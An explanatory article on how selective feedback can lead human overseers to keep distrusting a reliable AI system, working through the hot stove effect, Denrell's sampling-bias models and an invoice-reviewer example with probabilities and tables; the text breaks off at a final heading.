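# Why human overseers may learn to distrust reliable AI from sparse feedback

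## What does an overseer see of an AI's performance, and what stays hidden?

Human oversight of AI means keeping a person in a position to accept, check or override what an AI system recommends or does. The overseer might be a loan officer using a risk score, or an engineer in charge of an AI agent, a system that carries out a task in several steps and takes actions as well as giving answers. Overseers decide how much to rely on the system largely from experience, so how well they decide depends on which of its successes and failures they see.

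Suppose a reviewer in an accounts department lets an AI system check a supplier's invoice against the original order. The system approves an invoice that the company has already paid, and the reviewer spends an afternoon recovering the second payment. The reviewer then checks the next fifty invoices by hand. Doing so teaches the reviewer nothing more about the AI system, because the reviewer never sees whether it would have handled all fifty correctly or made mistakes on twenty of them.

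### Which outcomes reach the overseer

The two facts that matter about each piece of advice are whether the overseer followed it and whether it was right. Advice includes any action the system would have taken if the overseer had let it. An advisor is any source of advice, human or machine.

| | Advice was right | Advice was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Overseer followed it | A success. The overseer sees it under selective and under full feedback. | A failure. The overseer sees it under selective and under full feedback. |
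| Overseer did not follow it | A missed benefit. The overseer sees it only under full feedback. | An avoided failure. The overseer sees it only under full feedback. |

Selective feedback arrives only when the person takes a certain action, which in this table is following the advice. Full feedback tells the person how good the advice was whether or not they followed it. The reviewer's fifty invoices all fall in the bottom row, under selective feedback, so the reviewer cannot tell missed benefits from avoided failures.

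The theory of learning algorithms has the same distinction under other names. The textbook *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (2019) covers repeated choices among options of unknown value. Under bandit feedback, the learner sees only the reward of the option it chose. Under full feedback, it also sees what the other options would have given, as an investor who buys one stock can still look up how the rest did. The book also includes partial feedback, which falls between the two.

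Much real oversight is partial in this sense, and how much an overseer sees depends on the kind of system. Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in automation*, a review of how people come to depend on machines, point out that operators can watch a display that highlights possible targets even while they ignore its suggestions, but can watch an automatic pump controller only if they let it control the pump. An AI system that shows its verdict on every invoice is like the display. An agent that the reviewer has switched off is like the pump controller, because the reviewer can't see how it would have performed. Even when the verdict is visible, the reviewer must find out the truth about the invoice to know whether the verdict was right.

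Sometimes an overseer gets feedback only by overriding the AI's advice. *Optimal Policies for the Homogeneous Selective Labels Problem* (2020) gives the example of lending, where the lender observes repayment or default only after making the loan. If an AI system recommends refusing an applicant, the loan officer can learn whether the recommendation was right only by overriding it and lending. The same problem arises in hiring, and Einhorn and Hogarth (1981), in *Behavioral Decision Theory*, ask how anyone can assess the performance of job applicants they rejected. The table describes a common arrangement in which relying on the AI reveals its quality, so before applying it to a particular job, one has to check which decision makes the outcome visible.

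### Trust, reliance and what counts as reliable

Lee and See treat trust as an attitude, roughly the expectation that an advisor will help a person reach their goals when the result is uncertain and the person has something to lose. Reliance is the behaviour of acting on the advice or letting the system act. Trust and reliance often change together, but they don't have to. An overseer with a deadline may rely on a system they doubt, and another may think well of a system but still work by hand because setting it up takes too long. Checking fifty invoices by hand is therefore evidence of low reliance, but only indirect evidence of low trust.

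Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, give reliance an exact definition. A person's reliance level is

γ = Pr(the person chooses the AI's recommendation | the AI's recommendation differs from the person's own).

The condition after the bar matters because if the reviewer and the system would both have paid the invoice, an observer can't learn anything about reliance from the payment. For the same reason, *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of how researchers measure trust and reliance, sets out eight combinations where the table above has four. The person's first judgement, the AI's advice and the final decision can each be right or wrong. An observer needs all eight combinations to find out whether the advice changed anybody's mind, though four are enough for asking what an overseer can see.

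Undertrust means believing an advisor is less reliable than it is, and overtrust means believing it is more reliable than it is. Identifying either requires knowing the advisor's actual reliability as well as the overseer's belief about it. Distrust of a poor system is justified, so if the invoice system really does get half its cases wrong, the reviewer was right to stop using it. *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (Ventura, Katzke and colleagues, 2026), a study of AI systems that come with explanations of their outputs, argues that designers should aim for trust that matches what a system can do, rather than simply for more trust.

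An AI system is reliable, for a given overseer and task, when relying on it gives better results than whatever the overseer would realistically do instead. No fixed accuracy figure can settle this, because a system that is right on 90% of invoices is reliable if the reviewer would get 85% right but not if the reviewer would get 97% right. The realistic alternative is rarely the reviewer at their best, and may be the same reviewer at five o'clock with forty invoices left, or no check at all. The severity of errors also matters. A system that makes half as many errors is still the worse choice if each one does ten times as much harm. Guo and colleagues use a similar comparison in their framework. Their baseline is the higher of two expected scores, one from always taking the AI's recommendation and the other from always taking the person's own.

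Reliability in this sense depends on both the system and the task. The same AI may be very good at matching invoices to orders and poor at spotting forged invoices. Lee and See use the term "functional specificity" for how far a person's trust attaches to particular functions rather than to the system as a whole. An overseer whose trust has low functional specificity may stop using the AI for matching after it misses a forgery. The record of its matching performance then stops growing, even though nothing had gone wrong with the matching.

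The comparative definition also changes what counts as a mistake by the overseer. According to Raees and Papangelis, a common way of scoring experiments counts every acceptance of wrong advice as over-reliance and every rejection of right advice as under-reliance. By that scoring, a person who follows a system that is right 99 times in 100 makes an error on the one case it gets wrong, even though they had no way of telling it from the others. Guo and colleagues object to this scoring and instead compare the person's reliance level with that of an ideal decision-maker who has the same information. Their standard suits the present question better. The double payment shows neither that the reviewer was wrong to rely on the system nor that they were wrong to stop.

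### Using what seems best, or trying something to learn about it

After the double payment, the reviewer has two reasonable aims that conflict. The first is to get the next invoice right, which favours the method that currently looks better. The second is to find out which method is better, which may mean giving the system another invoice and risking another lost afternoon. Researchers call the first exploitation and the second exploration. The two conflict only when feedback is incomplete. As *The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* (2026) puts it, if the learner does not play an action, "its quality cannot be directly assessed". The standard example in *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) is medical treatment, where a doctor sees how the patient does on the treatment given and has to guess about the others.

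Einhorn and Hogarth describe a waiter in a busy restaurant who believes he can predict which customers will tip well, and who gives those customers better service. They do tip well, but perhaps only because of the service. To find out, he would have to serve some promising customers badly and some unpromising ones well, which will cost him money if his predictions are good. Einhorn and Hogarth doubt that people who understand this dilemma would necessarily choose to find out.

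An invented example shows how much can depend on whether a reviewer considers invoices one at a time or together. Suppose the reviewer thinks there is a 3 in 10 chance that the AI system is good and saves ten minutes an invoice, and a 7 in 10 chance that it is bad and adds ten minutes of repairs. Relying on it for a single invoice loses four minutes on average (0.3 × 10 − 0.7 × 10 = −4), so the reviewer should work by hand. Now suppose there are fifty invoices, and ten trials are enough to show whether the system is good. The trials lose 40 minutes on average. The reviewer then uses the system for the remaining forty invoices only if it is good, which would save 400 minutes, or 120 on average given the 3 in 10 chance. Running the trials therefore saves 80 minutes on average. But a reviewer who considers each invoice separately will never run them, because working by hand looks better every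 time.

### Three sources of sparse feedback

Feedback on an AI system can be sparse for three reasons, and they do not have the same effect on opinion.

An overseer who has seen only a few trials can misjudge how reliable an AI is. If a system is right with probability p, its observed success rate over n independent trials has a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)/n). For a system that is right 90% of the time, this is about 13 percentage points after five trials and about 4 after fifty. Roughly 8 in 100 overseers will see such a system fail at least twice in its first five attempts, a success rate of 60% or lower. A system that is right only half the time will succeed on all of its first five attempts about 3 times in 100. Small samples can therefore lead overseers to trust a system too little or too much, but by themselves they give no reason to expect undertrust to last longer than overtrust.

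Outcomes can also arrive late or never. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) warn in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* that in many domains people may not get timely feedback about what was true. An AI system may approve a contract clause that nobody tests until a dispute four years later. Until then, the overseer keeps their initial opinion of the system, so any initial overtrust persists.

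The third source is selective feedback, where the overseer sees outcomes only after relying on the system. Unlike the other two, it lets the overseer's opinion affect how much evidence comes in next. It is therefore the only one of the three that could, on its own, make the overseer's mistakes in one direction last longer than mistakes in the other.

In practice the sources overlap. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) is a case study of neurological prognosis, the forecasting of patients' recovery, where the treatment decision determines which patients go on to have an observable recovery. For the rest, the outcome does not exist, so no later audit can supply it.

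### The claim as a chain of conditions

The central claim is that overseers who get selective feedback will more often end up wrongly distrusting a reliable AI than wrongly trusting an unreliable one. This claim depends on three conditions, each of which can fail.

The first condition is that the overseer's estimate of the AI's performance is noisy. Some overseers of a reliable system will, by bad luck, have seen it do badly. The condition fails when the overseer starts with a long and representative record, such as several thousand past invoices with known answers.

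The second condition is that overseers use the AI less when they have a low estimate of its reliability. This fails where the employer requires staff to use the system or where the overseer has no workable alternative. It is weaker where reliance depends more on habit or workload than on the overseer's opinion of the system.

Condition 3 is that an overseer who uses the system less also learns less about it. This does not hold under full feedback, or when the overseer learns about the system in other ways, such as from a colleague who kept using it or a published test on similar work.

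Lee and See describe the loop that the last two conditions produce: people are unlikely to use a system they do not trust, and if they do not use it, they learn little that could restore their trust. If the first condition also holds, the loop can preserve distrust that was mistaken from the start. An overseer who thinks too well of the system, however, keeps using it and collecting evidence against that opinion. *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* (Denrell, 2024) discusses this asymmetry under its usual name, the hot stove effect.

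Relying on a system corrects an overseer's high opinion of it only if its failures come to light, and they may not. Lee and See note that people may monitor a highly trusted machine less often, so their trust can keep growing despite occasional faults. If the accounts department never reconciles its payments, nobody learns anything from a double payment. When failures stay hidden in this way, the claim gives no reason to expect more undertrust than overtrust.

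These conditions could hold for an overseer with no prejudice against machines, and for a human advisor as easily as for an AI. The claim could therefore explain algorithm aversion rather than restate it. Algorithm aversion is the choice of a person's judgement over that of a better-performing algorithm. If the reviewer avoids the system because they lack information, showing them how it would have done on the fifty invoices should bring them back, provided it did well. A reviewer who dislikes taking advice from software might see the same results and still work by hand.

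## How does one bad outcome turn into lasting distrust?

Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, named the hot stove effect after Mark Twain's remark that a cat that sits on a hot stove lid will never again sit on any stove lid, even a cold one. They showed that repeating whatever has worked can be enough to make people and organisations avoid risk and resist change, even without a trait such as a dislike of uncertainty, which was the usual explanation. A learner who repeats what has worked will abandon some options that looked worse at first than they really were. This happens most to risky options, because their results vary widely and a bad start is more likely, and to new ones.

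Denrell then applied the idea to opinions of other people in *Why Most People Disapprove of Me* (2005), arguing that bad impressions are more stable than good ones because people tend to stop meeting those they dislike. Bad impressions are more likely to change when two people meet often anyway, as colleagues at neighbouring desks do. This could explain why people think better of those near them and worse of members of other groups.

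*Adaptive Learning and Risk Taking* (Denrell, 2007) examines the choice between a sure thing and a gamble with the same average value. If the gamble's results are spread evenly around that average, a person who is indifferent to risk may still learn to prefer the sure thing, even when following the best possible learning policy. The person can instead learn to prefer the gamble if it usually turns out slightly better than average and occasionally much worse, as some AI systems do. If a system fails on one invoice in a hundred, 82% of reviewers will see no failure in their first twenty, and if the rare failure is very expensive, most of them will overrate the system at first.

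### From an outcome to the next decision

Models of the hot stove effect combine a rule for changing beliefs with a rule for choosing what to do next. A common rule for beliefs is

new belief = (1 − b) × old belief + b × latest outcome.

When advice is either right or wrong, the outcome is 1 if the advisor is right and 0 if it is wrong, and the belief is the overseer's estimate of how often it is right. The weight b lies between 0 and 1 and determines how much one result moves the belief. If b is 1/n on the nth task, the belief is the success rate so far. If b stays constant, recent results count for more than old ones.

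The choice rule makes reliance more likely when the belief is higher. Le Mens, Denrell and colleagues (2019), in *Information sampling, judgment and the environment*, use a rule in which each option's appeal grows with its estimated quality. For an overseer choosing between an advisor and their own judgement, one version is

chance of relying = 1 / (1 + e^(−s × (belief about advisor − belief about self))).

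Here s measures how sensitive the choice is to the difference between the two beliefs. At s = 0 the overseer chooses at random, with equal odds, and at very large values of s they always choose the option that looks better.

This example uses invented values, b = 0.3 and s = 20. An overseer is right 75% of the time alone and believes that the advisor is right 90% of the time. The chance that the overseer relies on the advisor for the next task is 95%. If the advisor fails on that task, the belief drops to 0.7 × 0.90 = 63% and the chance of relying drops to 8%. The overseer then takes twelve tasks on average to try the advisor again. The belief stays at 63% in the meantime, because under selective feedback the overseer sees no new results from the advisor. Even if the next trial goes well, the belief rises only to 74%, just below the 75% at which the overseer rates themselves.

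An overseer who wrongly rates a poor advisor at 99% has a more than 99% chance of relying on it for the next task, so they will see evidence against that rating almost immediately.

### An example worked through

Suppose the accounts reviewer, working alone, handles 75% of invoices correctly and the AI system handles 90% correctly. The reviewer knows the first figure but not the second. They rely on the system while its observed success rate is at least 75%, and otherwise work by hand. Feedback is selective, so the invoices they do by hand add nothing to the system's record. The figures below were calculated for this text, assuming that the system has the same chance of being right on every invoice, regardless of how it did on the others.

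If the first failure comes on the first, second or third invoice, the success rate is 0%, 50% or 67% respectively, and the reviewer stops relying on the method. If it comes on the fourth, the rate is exactly 75% and the reviewer continues. The chance of at least one failure in the first three invoices is 1 − 0.9³ = 27.1%, so more than a quarter of reviewers will give up on the better method by the third invoice.

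Some will give up later, after an unlucky run. To find the total, keep a tally equal to the number of successes minus three times the number of failures. The success rate is at least 75% exactly when there are at least three successes for every failure, which is when the tally is zero or more. The tally starts at zero, goes up by 1 with each success and down by 3 with each failure. For an advisor that is right with probability p, it changes on average by

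p − 3(1 − p) = 4p − 3

per task, which is 0.6 when p is 90%. The reviewer quits the first time the tally falls below zero.

The chance of this ever happening follows from the ballot theorem, a result about how often the winner of an election leads throughout the count. *Ruin probability for discrete risk processes* (Geček Tuđen, 2017) gives a version for tallies that never rise by more than 1 at a time but can fall by any whole number. If such a tally stands at k ≥ 0 after n tasks, the chance that it was above zero after every task is k/n. Suppose each success adds 1, a failure subtracts 3, and one of eight tasks fails. The tally ends at 7 − 3 = 4, and the failure is equally likely to have come in any of the eight places. The tally stayed above zero throughout only if the failure came in one of the last four places, since an earlier failure would have brought it to zero or below. The chance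 that it stayed above zero is therefore 4/8, which matches k/n.

Over a long series of tasks, k/n approaches the average change per task, so for any p above 75%, the chance that the tally stays above zero forever is 4p − 3.

The reviewer is slightly more tolerant than this, because they carry on when the tally is exactly zero. To stay above zero for ever, the tally must rise to 1 on the first task, which has probability p, and must never afterwards fall below 1. Never falling below 1 from a start at 1 is just as likely as never falling below 0 from a start at 0, which is what it takes for the reviewer never to quit. So

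4p − 3 = p × (chance of never quitting),

and therefore

chance of ever quitting = 1 − (4p − 3)/p = 3(1 − p)/p.

At 90% this is 0.3/0.9, or one third. About four in five of those who quit do so within the first three invoices.

| How often the advisor is right | Chance that the overseer quits within three tasks | Chance that the overseer ever quits |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 78.4% | 100% |
| 75% | 57.8% | 100% |
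| 80% | 48.8% | 75.0% |
| 90% | 27.1% | 33.3% |
| 95% | 14.3% | 15.8% |
| 99% | 3.0% | 3.0% |

The formula can also be stated in odds. The reviewer, who is right 75% of the time, has odds of 3 to 1, and an advisor who is right 90% of the time has odds of 9 to 1. The chance that the reviewer drops the advisor is the reviewer's odds divided by the advisor's, or 3/9. This works whenever the overseer's odds are a whole number to one. An expert who is right 90% of the time would drop a 99% advisor with probability 9/99, or 9.1%, three times as often as the reviewer would. Better overseers require a higher success rate, so one early failure is more likely to put a good advisor below it.

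Overseers are most likely to stop using an advisor that is only slightly better than they are, but quitting then adds the fewest errors. Three in four overseers will drop an advisor that is right 80% of the time, and each will then make only five more errors per hundred tasks. The average loss, which is the chance of quitting multiplied by the accuracy lost by quitting, is greatest when the advisor is right about 87% of the time. Overseers then make an average of 5.4 extra errors per hundred tasks, counting both those who quit and those who stay.

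### Why the mistake lasts in one direction

Now suppose the system is right only 60% of the time, so the reviewer would do better alone. It still has a 21.6% chance of getting the first three invoices right, which would reasonably impress the reviewer. But as they keep using it, the tally falls by an average of 0.6 per invoice, so every reviewer eventually drops the system. After the lucky start, the tally is 3, and it can end at most 3 below zero. That is a fall of no more than 6, so on average the reviewer drops the system within another ten invoices.

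By contrast, the third of reviewers who dropped the 90% system get no new evidence about it. A reviewer who dropped it after it failed on the first invoice will still have a record of no successes in one attempt a year later. Those who kept using it see its success rate approach 90%. In the long run, reviewers on average estimate that the system is right about 74% of the time, slightly less often than they are themselves.

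*The Hot Stove Effect* (2023), a review chapter, illustrates this asymmetry with restaurants. People return to the ones they liked and avoid the others. Both choices are sensible given what they believe, so the pattern is hard for diners to notice.

### The same overseer with full feedback

Suppose the department audits every invoice and tells the reviewer whether the system's verdict was right, including on invoices the reviewer did by hand. The reviewer follows the same rule as before. A third of reviewers still stop using the 90% system at some point, because early failures are just as likely. But the tally now keeps changing after they stop. A reviewer whose system failed on the first invoice has a tally of −3. The tally rises by an average of 0.6 per invoice, so it returns to zero after five more invoices on average, and the reviewer starts using the system again.

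Full feedback corrects undertrust in the reliable system. A reviewer may stop relying on it and start again more than once, but these interruptions eventually end. After 20 invoices, about 1 reviewer in 100 has seen the system be right less than 75% of the time, and after 100 invoices fewer than 1 in 100,000 have. Reviewers of the 60% system also see its verdicts, which in the long run confirm that they were right to stop.

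The reviewer follows the same rule in both cases, so the permanent distrust must come from the missing outcomes. Denrell's theory in *Adaptive Learning and Risk Taking* similarly implies that people take more risks when they also learn what the options they passed up would have yielded, and Denrell reports that experiments are consistent with this.

### Dislike of machines and the weight of bad news

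The reviewer in the example judges the system against their own accuracy, counts every outcome once, and has no dislike of machines. Denrell's summary of this line of research similarly traces the biases to the set of experiences people get rather than to limits in how they think.

A dislike of machines would make this worse. If the reviewer is right 75% of the time but demands that software be right at least 80% of the time, each failure cancels four successes instead of three, and the chance of dropping a system that is right 90% of the time rises to 4 × 0.1/0.9 = 44.4%.

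Overweighting bad news has a larger effect. If the reviewer counts each failure twice, one failure cancels six successes, and the chance of quitting doubles to 66.7%. The reviewer is now certain to eventually drop advisors that are right between 75% and about 86% of the time, just as with poor advisors. These advisors are better than the reviewer, but their tally no longer rises on average.

Yang, Schemanske and Searle (2021) found in *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* that an automated aid's failures lowered people's trust in it more than its successes raised it. The study asked 75 people to recognise pictures they had seen earlier, with help from an aid that was right 70%, 80% or 90% of the time. In each of 40 trials, participants picked one of two pictures, saw the aid's suggestion, made a final choice, learned whether it was correct and then rated their trust in the aid.

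This is weaker evidence of overweighting than it looks, because a surprising event should change a belief more than an expected one. Under the updating rule above, a belief moves by b × (outcome − belief). Someone who believes that an aid is right 90% of the time will therefore lower that belief by 0.9b after a failure and raise it by only 0.1b after a success. The failure moves the belief nine times as far, even though both outcomes get the same weight b.

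Yang and colleagues also found that when the aid was wrong, trust fell further if the participant's final answer was wrong too. This is harder to explain as even-handed learning, because the aid had made the same error either way. They call it outcome bias. For the accounts reviewer, a double payment that goes through would damage trust more than an identical mistake that the reviewer catches. The mistakes that go through are the ones made while relying on the system, so outcome bias would add to the loss of trust mainly in the cases that decide whether the reviewer stops using it. The experiment does not show whether this loss of trust would last under selective feedback, because participants could work out after every trial whether the aid had been right.

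### If the overseer sometimes tries again

The reviewer in the example would go back to the system as soon as its observed success rate reached 75%, so stubbornness does not explain why they quit for good. The rate cannot reach 75% because the reviewer has stopped using the system, so no new results are added.

Real overseers may try the system again out of curiosity or because they are short of time, so their distrust may not be permanent. Suppose a reviewer who has stopped trusting the system still gives it one invoice in twenty. If the system fails on the first invoice, the tally takes five more observations on average to recover. That now means about 100 invoices, twenty times as many as under full feedback. Over that period, the reviewer handles 95 invoices by hand and makes about 14 more errors than the system would have.

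In the model of Le Mens and colleagues nobody ever quits for good, since every option keeps some chance of being chosen, and low opinions persist all the same. The learner in this model chooses repeatedly between two options whose payoffs vary around fixed averages μ₁ and μ₂ in a bell-shaped pattern with variance σ². When nothing else favours either option, the learner's long-run average belief about the first is

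μ₁ − (s × b / (2 − b)) × σ² × w.

Here w is the chance that a learner who knew both true averages would pick the other option. The belief is too low on average for any positive s, and the error grows with the variability of the payoffs, the weight on new results (b) and the sensitivity of choice to belief (s). With Le Mens and colleagues' illustrative values (averages of 2 and 2.5, a variance of 4, b = 0.5 and s = 1), the learner on average values the first option at 1.17 and the second at 2.0. The error persists over time because b stays constant, so old evidence fades and new runs of bad luck can push the belief down again. Denrell has also shown that the negative bias remains when a low opinion only reduces the number of further observations, and that it affects most Bayesian learners, who are idealised learners that revise their beliefs by the rules of probability.

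Slower learning makes a reviewer less likely to drop a reliable system, but also slower to drop a poor one. Denrell and March found that learners take up risky and new options more often when they adapt more slowly, adapt less precisely or remember less reliably, but that they also become more likely to persist with poor options. Both effects appear if the reviewer starts with a good opinion of the system, as if it had already handled three invoices correctly. The chance of dropping the 90% system then falls from 33.3% to 8.6%, but the average number of invoices it takes to drop the 60% system can be as high as ten, compared with at most five before.

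### If the advisor changes

Developers update AI systems, so a system's past record can overstate or understate its current reliability. A reviewer may be right to drop a system that gets 60% of invoices right. If an update then raises its accuracy to 90%, the old record stays the same and the reviewer's distrust becomes a mistake, even though the reviewer did nothing wrong and had no bad luck.

If a system gets worse, a reviewer can instead trust it for too long. After 100 invoices at 90% accuracy, the tally is about 60. If accuracy then drops to 60%, the tally falls by 0.6 per invoice, and the reviewer will keep relying on the system for roughly another 100 invoices. A reviewer who gives recent results more weight would notice sooner. With b fixed at 0.1 and an average run of results, the reviewer's belief would fall from 90% to below 75% in seven invoices.

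That alertness makes the reviewer more likely to drop a good system. With b = 0.1, three failures in a row will take any belief below 75%, however good the earlier record. A system that is right 90% of the time will produce such a run after about 1,100 invoices on average. A reviewer who stops using the system when belief falls below 75% is therefore certain to drop it eventually if they forget old successes, but has a two-in-three chance of keeping it forever if they remember everything.

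People may also behave differently when they know that their options can change. Biele, Erev and Ert, in *Learning, risk attitude and hot stoves in restless bandit problems*, ran two experiments on choices among options whose payoffs shifted over time. The typical participant did not learn to avoid risk, which the researchers say contradicts the hot stove effect. Participants were also sensitive to the probabilities that governed the changes. A plausible explanation is that people have a reason to retry an option that once failed if it may have changed since. If so, an overseer who expects frequent updates should recover from a bad start more often than the reviewer in the example, though an overseer who never hears about the updates would not have this reason to try again.

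### If there is news from others

The reviewer in the example works alone. Regular reports from a colleague who still used the system would come close to full feedback.

Other people can also help without sharing any information, by making a second trial more likely. Le Mens and colleagues study popularity as one such influence. A doctor may use their hospital's standard treatment despite a poor personal experience with it, and will then see more of its results. Popularity raises the average opinion when it mainly leads people with low opinions to try again, because they can then find out that they were wrong. But in the numerical case above, making the worse option sufficiently more popular raises its average estimated value from 1.17 to 1.76 and lowers the better option's from 2.0 to 1.41, so the learner ends up preferring the worse option.

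Popularity can also make people's opinions of an option worse. If it mainly leads those who already like the option to use it more, it corrects overly high opinions faster without changing the low ones. Encouraging a department's staff to use an AI system would have this effect if only the enthusiasts responded.

Le Mens and colleagues tested which case applies in practice by looking at whether 455,903 members of a hotel group's loyalty programme returned to the same hotel within 180 days of a first stay. A hotel's popularity, measured by its number of recent online ratings, raised the chance of return most among guests who had given low satisfaction scores. This pattern should improve opinions, but they did not track whether the returning guests changed their minds.

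In *Opinion Homogenization and Polarization*, Konovalova and Le Mens model an option's popularity as depending on what people have learned about it. Each person's chance of trying an option rises with their own opinion of it and with the average opinion of the people they are connected to. Opinions tend to converge within a connected group and can diverge between groups that have no contact. Two accounts departments with the same AI system could therefore settle on opposite views of it, each supported by its own staff's experience.

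Sharing experience does not always help, because a group can stop learning in the same way as an individual. Denrell gives the example of online reviews, where customers avoid products with poor ratings, so few people write the reviews that would correct those ratings. Le Mens, Kovacs and colleagues (2023) call this the collective hot stove effect. In the invoice example, if ten reviewers keep separate records of the 90% system and see different invoices, the chance that all ten give up on it is about 1 in 59,000. If they all follow one shared record from the start, the chance that they all give up is 1 in 3.

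## Does distrust still arise if the overseer only relies less, or reasons perfectly?

The accounts reviewer in the worked example either used the system or dropped it. Many overseers just rely on it less after a bad start, for example by giving it five invoices a week instead of fifty. Denrell proved in a 2020 conference paper that their opinion of the system still ends up too low on average, even though new results keep coming in, and extended the proof in the 2024 version.

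### Fewer observations after a bad start

In the first stage of Denrell's two-stage model, the learner observes k payoffs and averages them. If that average is above a threshold c, the learner observes h more payoffs in the second stage, and otherwise l more. The final belief is the average of all the payoffs observed. Payoffs are normally distributed with a true mean of zero and standard deviation σ. For the reviewer, a payoff could be the time the system saves on one invoice compared with manual work, so a true mean of zero describes a system exactly as good as working by hand.

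The expected final average is

−[σ√k (h − l) / (√(2π) (k + l)(k + h))] × e^(−c²k / 2σ²).

This is below zero whenever h is larger than l, meaning a good start brings more observations than a bad one. In Denrell's example, the learner starts with two observations, then takes ten more if their average is positive and one more if it is negative. With σ = 1, the expected final average is −0.141. Denrell reports that 58.7% of the final averages are negative. An exact calculation gives 58.5% for any σ.

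A learner whose first two payoffs average +1 has a total of 2. If it takes ten more, they add nothing on average, so its expected final average is 2/12, or 1/6. A learner whose first two payoffs average −1 has a total of −2 and takes only one more, so its expected final average is −2/3. Good and bad luck are equally common and equally large at the start, but the later payoffs shrink the effect of good luck more.

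The same weights give −0.141. Half the learners start above zero, by 0.564 on average, and end at 0.094. The other half start equally far below zero and end at −0.376. The average of the two endpoints is −0.141.

Changing the number of observations after a bad start, while keeping ten after a good one, gives these results:

| Further observations after a bad start | Expected final average | Learners who end below the true mean |
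|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.235 | 68.3% |
| 1 | −0.141 | 58.5% |
| 2 | −0.094 | 55.8% |
| 5 | −0.034 | 52.3% |
| 10 | 0 | 50.0% |
| 40 | +0.034 | 46.8% |

A single extra observation removes 40% of the bias that complete avoidance would cause, so an overseer who is unwilling to use a system much should still use it a little.

The last factor in the equation depends on the distance between the threshold and the true mean. In the example, moving the threshold one standard deviation away from the true mean cuts the bias to 37% of its original size, and moving it two standard deviations away cuts it to 2%. The bias therefore mostly affects advisors whose true quality is close to the point where the overseer would start using them less, because a much better advisor will rarely start badly enough to lose observations.

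### The general result

Denrell's first theorem covers any distribution of payoffs with true mean u, not just a bell-shaped one. It also replaces the single threshold with any rule that sets the number of further observations (at least one) based on the average of the first ones. The expected final average is below u if that number rises with the first average, and above u if it falls.

The proof depends on the weight of the first-stage average in the final average. If the first stage has k observations and the learner then takes n more, this weight is k/(k + n). The bias equals the covariance between the first-stage average and its weight, which measures whether the two rise and fall together. When the learner takes more observations after a good start, higher first-stage averages get smaller weights, so the covariance and the bias are negative.

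A similar theorem holds for learners who give each new result a constant weight b, provided their initial belief is correct. With b = 0.3, an early impression keeps 70% of its influence after one more observation and less than 3% after ten.

Suppose the reviewer tries the 90% system on two invoices, then on ten more if it gets both right and on one more if it doesn't. The average record will show a success rate of 86%. About 60% of reviewers end with a record slightly above 90%, but the 19% who see an early failure average about 62%, which pulls the overall average down. Denrell's proof that most learners end up with estimates that are too low assumes payoffs spread symmetrically around their mean, but the results of a system that is nearly always right are lopsided. For such a system, sparse feedback leaves a minority of overseers with a far too low opinion and most of the rest with a slightly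 too high one.

Denrell notes that the bias disappears as observations accumulate. If learners take 100 more observations after a good start and 10 more after a bad one, the expected average is −0.041. With 1,000 and 100, it is −0.005. But the bias disappears only if learners with a bad start also take more observations. If they still take just one more while those with a good start take thousands, the bias grows to −0.188. The bias also does not fade for the constant-weight learners of the previous section.

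### When distrust leads to more checking

The second half of the theorem matters for oversight because an error often makes people look more closely. Suppose the reviewer takes one more result if the 90% system gets the first two invoices right, and ten more if it makes a mistake. Reviewers now observe 94% accuracy on average, overstating the system's reliability, because those who see an early error collect more evidence that corrects for it, while those who have a lucky start soon stop.

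An overseer may rely on the system less but check more of its work, and the direction of the bias then depends on whether the number of verified results rises or falls. For example, a reviewer might normally let the system handle 100 invoices a week and check five of them against the orders. After a bad error, the reviewer lets it handle only 20 but checks them all, so the number of verified results rises from five to 20 a week. If such reviewers judge the system by the invoices they checked, their opinions will on average be too high. If the reviewer instead let the system handle only three invoices a week and checked them all, the number of verified results would fall to three, and the bias would again be towards undertrust.

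A reviewer who counts every unchecked invoice as a success will have an even higher opinion of the system. So knowing that an overseer used an AI system less after an error isn't enough to predict whether they will overestimate or underestimate its reliability. An observer also has to know how many of the system's results the overseer checked before and after.

### Learners who weigh the evidence correctly

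The learner in Denrell's basic model gives as much weight to an average of three results as to an average of twelve. A Bayesian learner follows the rules of probability, so it gives the smaller sample less weight. In one sense, this removes the bias.

Whether a belief is biased depends on what one averages over. One can hold the advisor fixed and average over the learners who meet it. In that case, a plain average of a fixed number of results is unbiased, while a Bayesian belief is generally biased towards the learner's prior, the belief they start with. In Denrell's example, the prior has mean 0 and variance 1, and each observation has noise of variance 1. If the true value is 5, the expected belief after one observation is 2.5, halfway between the prior mean and the true value.

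Bayesian beliefs are unbiased if we instead average over all the advisors a learner might have met, in the proportions that the prior assumes. The average belief then equals the prior mean, however the learner decides when to seek more evidence. If a learner could predict that the next results would lower their belief on average, they should have lowered it already. So the average belief cannot drift between the stages, even though each learner's current belief determines how much evidence comes next.

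Most Bayesian learners nevertheless end below the prior mean if a higher belief brings more observations. Denrell proves this for bell-shaped priors and payoffs. In simulations with the same sampling rule as before (two observations, then ten or one), 53.4% of learners ended below the prior mean when the noise had variance 1, and 57.7% did in a noisier case. The paper lists the noisier case as having a variance of 5, but 57.7% matches a standard deviation of 5, and a variance of 5 gives 55.9%.

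An invented example shows how reviewers' average estimate of reliability can be right while most of their estimates are too low. A thousand reviewers each get a different AI system. Half the systems are right 90% of the time and half 60%, and the reviewers know this split but not which kind they have. A reviewer whose system fails on the first invoice stops using it. The others continue long enough to find out which kind they have.

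The failures on the first invoice come from 50 good systems and 200 poor ones. Each of these 250 reviewers correctly concludes that there is a 20% chance that their system is good. Of the other 750, 450 learn that theirs is good and 300 that theirs is poor. The average belief is

(250 × 20% + 450 × 100% + 300 × 0%) / 1,000 = 50%,

which is where everyone started. But 550 reviewers now think that their system is probably poor, when only 500 systems are. The extra 50 are the reviewers of good systems that failed on the first invoice. Nobody is left wrongly trusting a poor system, because everyone who went on using one found out.

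The average balances because the reviewers who stopped early are less certain. They put the chance of a good system at 20% rather than zero, which is slightly too high for the 200 who have a poor system and much too low for the 50 who have a good one. The effects on behaviour are uneven, though. The 200 rightly avoid a poor system, so their slight overestimate does no harm, but the 50 avoid a good one.

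### Knowing how the evidence came about

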